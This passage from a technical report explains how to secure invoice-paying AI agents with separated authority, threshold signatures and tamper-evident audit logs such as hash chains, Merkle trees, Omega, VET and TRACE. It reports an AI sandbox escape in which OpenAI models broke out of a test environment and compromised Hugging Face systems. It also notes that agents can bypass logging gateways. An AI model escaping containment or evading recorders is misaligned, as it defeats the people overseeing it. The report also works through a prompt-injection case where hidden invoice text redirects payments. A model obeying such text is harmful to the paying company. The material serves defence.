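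### Separating powers among agents

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes dividing authority by function. He argues that current agents can plan, carry out and evaluate their own actions, and that better training of individual models will not solve this problem. His design has three branches, modeled on a government's:

- **Legislation** sets the rules for a task and stores them in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.
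- **Execution** does the work inside attested TEEs.
- **Adjudication** checks the output before the system releases it or takes any irreversible action. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", an organization that operates through a blockchain.

The invoice company could apply the principle without a blockchain. The finance department would set the payment limit, the orchestrator would propose payments, and a separately managed program would check and release them. A fraudster who took over the orchestrator could not raise the limit or release the money.

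Ruan's working paper has not gone through peer review. He works for the NetX Foundation, and the paper promotes NetX's blockchain and token. Its main example, a financial settlement across several countries, is a design, not a test of a running system.

The table shows how far some of these proposals have come.

| Proposal | Do several parties have to agree? | State |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, enough signers to satisfy the policy | Experiments on simulated tasks |
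| *Quantifying Trust* | Yes, the assistant and either the underwriter or the human | Formally defined rule |
| 0G, a platform for AI agents | Yes, several machines support a model's answer | Early stage and costly in 2025, according to Grigor and colleagues |
| Olas, another such platform | Only if the user chooses this option | Rarely deployed in 2025, according to Grigor and colleagues |
| CrossGuard | No, TEEs attest to each other | Published architecture |
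| *TrustMee* | No, it checks attestation reports | Working implementation |
| Ruan | Yes, the adjudicator must accept the result | Design |

### Delays, refusals and collusion

Each additional party takes time to respond. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, says that requiring several signatures limits the damage if an agent leaks or misuses its credentials, but may be too slow for high-frequency financial operations. Invoices can usually wait a few minutes, but a payment that needs a clerk's signature may be delayed over a weekend.

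A stricter rule also blocks more legitimate payments. If each party is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, a two-of-three rule stops payments about 0.7% of the time, and a three-of-three rule stops them about 14% of the time. Under a three-of-three rule, a single malicious party could also stop every payment by refusing to sign.

Threshold rules do not protect against parties that collude. If two signers report to the same manager, that manager may be able to direct both. Agents make the problem worse because they are easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues warn that one agent could run as hundreds of copies to inflate its vote. Attestation ties a credential to a particular enclave, which makes copying harder, but an attacker can still set up enclaves on several machines. The company should name its signers in advance, count each only once and know who controls them.

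### Approval without scrutiny

A clerk who receives 200 requests a day may start approving them without reading them. Even a careful clerk can approve the wrong thing if the screen leaves out part of what the bank will do. As described earlier, Omega's policy language allows an approval request that identifies a transfer only by the function's name. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) is about tying an approval to the action's effect and displaying that effect through software the user can trust. In the invoice example, the clerk's signature should cover the exact account and amount, and the clerk should see both on a screen that the orchestrator does not control.

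Reserving human approval for the riskiest payments would give the clerk time to look properly at each request.

### One invoice that misleads every replica

Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice telling the model to pay a different account. All three replicas read the invoice, and if they run the same model, they may all follow the instructions and propose the same transfer. The comparison code would then approve the payment because their structured votes match, even though the votes are not independent checks.

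The fraudster has not stolen any signer's key. The authority cut is still two, but it rests on the assumption that honest signers do not approve unsupported false claims, and the hidden instructions have made them do so. Using different models would help only if the instructions failed to mislead at least two of them.

Giving the parties different information is safer. One replica could read the invoice, while the checking program works only from the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier register. Hidden text in the invoice could then affect the proposed payment but not the check. To prevent this fraud, the company would have to require both signatures.

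This still would not have stopped the Acme fraud, because the register was wrong. Besides calling Acme on a known number, the company could require Acme to sign any change of bank account with a key it registered when they began doing business. Acme would have to keep that key outside the mailbox the fraudster broke into.

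## Audit logs that the orchestrator cannot quietly rewrite

If a fraudulent payment gets through despite the extra signatures, the company's accountant will have to work out what happened from the orchestrator's log. An attestation report is little help, because it identifies the software the hardware loaded but does not record what that software did afterward. A log on an ordinary server is not much better, because the operator can edit it, and an attacker who has taken over the orchestrator can stop it from writing the entries that would expose the attack.

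A tamper-evident log lets readers detect changes to its entries but does not prevent them. An operator who controls the disk can still delete the whole file, so the company needs copies elsewhere.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest version is a hash chain. The program stores a hash with every entry and includes the previous hash in the calculation:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)`

Here *e_i* is entry number *i*, *h_(i-1)* is the hash stored with the entry before it, and *H* is a public hash function such as SHA-256. The chain begins with a fixed value, *h_0*. Part of the invoice orchestrator's log might look like this:

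```
h1 = H(h0, "invoice 20417 received, $4,800")
h2 = H(h1, "matching agent: match")
h3 = H(h2, "account agent: no match")
h4 = H(h3, "payment ordered, $4,800")
```

The third entry is embarrassing because it shows that the orchestrator paid despite a warning. If the operator changes it to "match", an accountant who recalculates *h3* will get a value that differs from the one in the log. If the operator also replaces *h3*, the mismatch will appear at *h4* instead.

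But anyone can calculate *H*, so the operator could replace every hash from the third entry onward. The forged chain would be consistent, and the accountant could detect it only by comparing the latest hash with a copy the operator cannot change. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because the first three entries still form a valid chain if the operator deletes the fourth.

| What the operator does | Does recalculating the chain reveal it? | Does a copy of the latest hash reveal it? |
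|---|---|---|
| Changes an entry and leaves the hashes alone | Yes | Yes |
| Changes an entry and replaces all later hashes | No | Yes |
| Deletes the last entries | No | Yes |
| Stops the orchestrator from recording an action | No | No |

When the orchestrator sends its latest log hash to an outside auditor, that hash protects only the entries that existed at the time. If the orchestrator sends one every hour, the operator can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

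Hash chains are already common in software for agents. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a gateway that uses one to record every attempted tool call, policy decision and outcome. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for chained records that includes the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome.

### Proving one entry among a million

To check a single entry against the latest hash of a chain, the accountant needs every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the calculation is:

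`root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )`

To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the log's keeper supplies *d* and *H(a, b)*. The accountant hashes the entry to get *c*, hashes *c* together with *d*, hashes *H(a, b)* together with the result, and compares the answer with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (roughly 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

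Such a proof lets the bank check the entry for one payment without reading the company's other entries. The keeper can use a similarly short proof to show that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Neither proof shows that the orchestrator recorded everything it did.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest keeper could maintain two logs, one for the company that leaves out a payment to a fraudster and another for the bank that includes it. Each log has its own root, and every proof the keeper gives either reader is valid. The company and the bank will notice only if they compare roots.

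Outside witnesses can make that comparison routinely:

1. The keeper sends each new root to several independent witnesses, with a proof that the new tree extends the previous one.
2. Each witness checks the proof against the last root it signed. If the proof is valid, it signs the new root.
3. The company and the bank accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

An honest witness never signs the roots of two conflicting histories. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Getting both roots accepted would take eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The witnesses see only hashes, so they do not learn what is in the invoices, but they also cannot tell whether an entry is true.

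Apple's register of software images depends on the same principle, since a public list protects users only if everyone sees the same one.

The invoice company could also pay a third party to hold its records. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) defines an open format for agent records held in independent custody. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, keeps the infrastructure for storing them proprietary. Independent custody protects against the orchestrator's operator, but the custodian could still show different records to different readers unless someone checks.

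### How a TEE and a log support each other

All these methods detect changes made after the recorder has written an entry. *VOLT Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' logs, warns that its chain provides "tamper evidence, not 'truth'", because an attacker who controls the recorder can write a consistent false history from the start.

Signing the entries does not help if the attacker has the signing key. The documentation for *cMCP* (2026), an open-source gateway that checks agents' tool calls, notes that anyone with a key held in ordinary software can rebuild a valid audit chain after the fact. If the recorder keeps its key in a TEE, an attestation report can tie that key to the recorder's code, so a reader can conclude that this code wrote the entries. That conclusion fails if an attacker has forged the report, and the signature then makes a false log more convincing.

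The TEE's protected memory is lost when the machine restarts, so the orchestrator has to keep its payment history on the operator's disk. Encryption stops the operator from reading or changing the history but not from restoring an old copy, a weakness that a log can fix.

Suppose entry 814 records the payment of Acme's invoice. The operator shuts down the machine, restores a disk copy that ends at entry 811 and restarts the orchestrator. The old entries are genuine and decrypt correctly, but they don't include the payment, so the orchestrator pays Acme again.

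An orchestrator can detect missing recent log entries with a trusted counter, a number that can only increase and is kept where the operator cannot reset it, such as in a security chip or on a group of other protected machines. The orchestrator increases the counter with each entry and includes the number in the entry. If it restarts and finds that the last entry is number 811 but the counter is at 814, it stops. The counter cannot recover the missing entries. A crash after the counter increases but before the entry is saved would also look like an attack, so the designers need a safe way to recover from ordinary failures.

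### Omega's log

Omega combines most of these parts. Its runtime keeps an append-only log for each application, and Bodea and colleagues list what it records:

- the launch and termination of each agent
- the tasks that agents receive
- calls to Omega's own functions, including queries to the model, tool calls and messages to other agents
- the policy engine's decisions
- the production of results

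The logger runs alongside the policy engine and builds each entry in protected memory. The agents therefore do not write their own log entries, although they can still put false statements in the messages that the logger records. Omega stores the action logs in the same encrypted system as the agents' long-term memory, where a trusted counter numbers the entries.

If the invoice company used Omega, it would receive the relevant part of the log with each result. For a disputed payment, an accountant could see that the account agent had replied, that the orchestrator had requested a transfer and that the policy engine had allowed it. Attestation would show that the entries came from a genuine Omega instance. Bodea and colleagues also intend to let regulators check on demand whether agents stayed within their limits.

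Omega writes entries in batches so that many agents can work at once without waiting for the disk. A payment could therefore go unrecorded if the operator cut the power after the orchestrator had sent it but before it had saved the batch. The company could prevent this by saving one entry with the payment order's details before sending the order and another with the bank's answer. After a restart, the log would show any order without an answer, and someone could ask the bank about it. This would slow each payment slightly, which matters little for invoices.

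In the measured prototype, which had no hardware barrier around the agents, an agent that escaped its software sandbox could have interfered with the logger.

### Is the log complete?

Proofs about a log's entries cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Khare, a developer who offers a recording tool for coding agents, explains that a proxy for the Model Context Protocol records only the requests that pass through it, and a wrapper around a function records only calls to that function. The resulting hash chain can be intact even if half the session is missing from it.

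The company can try to route every action through the recorder. Omega's design does this by sending all tool calls through the layer that keeps the log. A gateway such as cMCP cannot ensure this by itself, because an agent that can run commands on its machine may be able to contact a tool directly. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), a later version of the gateway's documentation, lists a sandbox for confining agents on Linux but describes it as experimental.

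Keeping credentials inside the recorder can also prevent some actions from bypassing the log. If the bank key exists only there, no other program can order a payment, even one with full network access. The recorder can then write the log entry, add the key and send the order. This makes the log complete for payments as long as the recorder's code is correct and nobody steals the key. This method does not cover an agent that sends supplier data to a website that requires no key.

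The company can also compare the log with records that other parties keep. Accountants already do this when they reconcile a firm's books with its bank statement, and the same comparison works for an orchestrator:

| Bank's record | Orchestrator's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | No entry | The recorder missed it, or someone used the bank key elsewhere |
| No payment | Entry | The bank refused the order, the order never arrived, or the entry is false |
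| Payment | Entry with a different account or amount | Someone altered the order or the entry |

The company should get these records directly from the bank, since a compromised orchestrator could leave out any that would expose it. If the records have to pass through the orchestrator, the bank can sign them and number them consecutively, so the company can tell from a gap in the numbers that one is missing.

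Receipts work well for payments because banks keep careful records, but other services may keep none. If the account agent copies the whole supplier register, the company can detect it from receipts only if the database records which rows the agent read. An outside model provider may know it received a request but have no reason to issue a receipt.

### Verifiable execution traces

Grigor and colleagues' framework, VET, handles this last case by generating its own proof, a verifiable execution trace that lists the model's output, tool calls, inputs and results at each step. A separate document describes the agent's configuration and how to check each component. A verifier can then test whether an output came from the declared agent without having to trust the host, the machine's operator.

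Reported incidents explain the demand for audit logs that cannot be quietly rewritten. Some developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain, and others allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorize salary payouts. An ordinary log would be weak evidence in such a dispute because the accused developer would have written it.

For calls that involve a secret, such as a paid model's access key, VET uses the notarized transcripts described earlier. An independent notary joins the encrypted connection, and the agent's owner can later reveal selected parts of the transcript without revealing the key. A notarized call usually takes less than three times as long as a normal one, so a two-second request would take up to about six seconds, which is acceptable for invoices but not for a fast conversation. For public data such as market prices,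 the researchers found that a proxy in a TEE was often enough and added less overhead. They combined both methods in a trading agent that produces proofs for each decision.

VET does not prevent missing entries, because the host can still publish only the results it likes. Grigor and colleagues use "completeness" to mean that a verifier will accept the proof of any honest run, not that every run is published. A dishonest host could, for example, run a trading agent ten times and reveal only the run that recommends buying the host's own token. The proof of that run would still be valid. To prevent this, the agent would have to register each run with an outside log before the host knew the result.

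### TRACE

Companies that want such evidence from several vendors need a common format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification led by OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software for AI. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on August 25 that it would govern TRACE, with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) gives an example record for a payment agent. Its main fields are:

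| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | The type of TEE and its measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules and whether the system enforced them |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the transcript and the number of calls |
| Build provenance | Which system built the software |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict on the evidence |
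| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log |

The example reports three tool calls but does not identify the tools. An accountant would need the underlying log to learn whether one of the calls was a payment, and could then use the record's hash to check that nobody had changed the log. Version 0.2 adds an entry for each call with the tool's name, the data class and the policy decision.

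cMCP is the reference implementation of TRACE. It checks each call inside a TEE, adds the call and the decision to a hash chain, and by default produces one signed record at the end of a session. Readers have to look at the settings in that record. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs forbidden calls but lets them through, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks them. It can also run without a TEE, in which case the record has a signature but no hardware evidence. A verifier that checked only the signature would repeat the mistake that Taiko's verifier made with debugging mode.

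*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) sets out the limits clearly, although Siddique leads TRACE at OPAQUE. The evidence currently covers which tools the agent called through the gateway, the policy decision on each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. It does not cover the tool's own software or show that the policy was good. Siddique also acknowledges that TEE.fail can extract attestation keys. The example record contains a hash of an Anthropic model's weights, but a gateway that calls such a model on the provider's servers cannot calculate that hash itself.

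In July, Siddique said the work of linking each record to a public log was still in progress. Until that works, whoever holds the records could show an auditor some and withhold others.

The sponsors make broader claims than Siddique, who limits the evidence to what passes through the gateway. In a press release, OPAQUE (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that companies can prove what AI agents "actually did". The company also reports 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks, but downloads include automated installations and repeated tests, so they do not show how many organizations rely on it. The arrangements for developing the standard also seem unsettled. OPAQUE's release named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) says in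 a correction that the sponsors' statements no longer mention the group.

OPAQUE supports its case with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OPAQUE argues that a sandbox's settings do not prove which controls stayed in force or what the models did. That is true, but OPAQUE does not identify any record that investigators lacked or explain how TRACE would have supplied it. The models escaped by an unexpected route, and if their traffic also avoided the gateway, a TRACE record would have listed only the calls that stayed inside the rules. Investigators would then have needed records from elsewhere, such as Hugging Face's servers.

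### Reading the log

Even a complete and accurate log cannot recover stolen money. The accountant may find the evidence within minutes, but the fraudster may already have moved the money to another bank. Preventing the loss requires a check before the payment, such as the threshold approval described earlier.

A log also doesn't explain why a model made a decision. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes structured records of an agent's operations, their context, and "cognitive" events. Recording the reasoning that a model writes down can help an investigator see where a false statement entered the process, but that reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the model's answer. If hidden text in an invoice redirected a payment, the model's explanation might mention only that the account "appeared correct". The original invoice is better evidence, so the company should keep it and put its hash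 in the log.

Somebody also has to read the entries. With 200 invoices a day and perhaps 20 entries for each, the invoice company would produce 4,000 entries a day, more than a clerk could examine. Software can search them for known warning signs. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes a tool that runs test tasks and compares an agent's recorded behavior with the capabilities it declares to other agents. This comparison would reveal a matching agent that sent email without declaring that it could.

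The log would not reveal the Acme fraud by itself. It would show a change to the supplier register, two reports of a match and an allowed payment, none of which would look unusual. Once the real Acme complained, the accountant could search the log for every payment to the fraudulent account, find out when the clerk had changed the register and stop any payment still waiting.

### Privacy and access

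A log detailed enough to settle a dispute contains supplier names, account numbers, prices and perhaps employees' messages, so anyone who steals it gets much of what the TEE was protecting. The company also cannot simply delete a person's details from a hash chain, because the deletion looks like tampering.

A company can keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hashes in the log, so that it can delete the details later and the chain remains valid. A plain hash is weak protection for a nine-digit account number, because a computer can try all billion possible values within minutes. The recorder should combine each detail with a long random value before hashing it. If the company later deletes both the detail and the random value, the hash reveals nothing useful.

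Because the entries in TRACE version 0.2 leave out details, an auditor would see that the policy engine had allowed a confidential call to the bank, but not which account received the money. That is enough to check that the gateway applied its policy, but not to trace the Acme fraud.

Different readers therefore need different access. The bank can receive the entries for its own payments, with proofs that they are in the log. The company's auditor needs the full records, and regulators may too. Sharif designed his format partly for the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, though paying invoices probably does not count as high-risk.

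The operator doesn't need to read these details to store the log. But if the only key that decrypts it is inside the orchestrator's TEE, a hardware failure could leave investigators unable to read the records. The recorder can avoid this by also encrypting each entry for the auditor, whose private key stays off the operator's machines.
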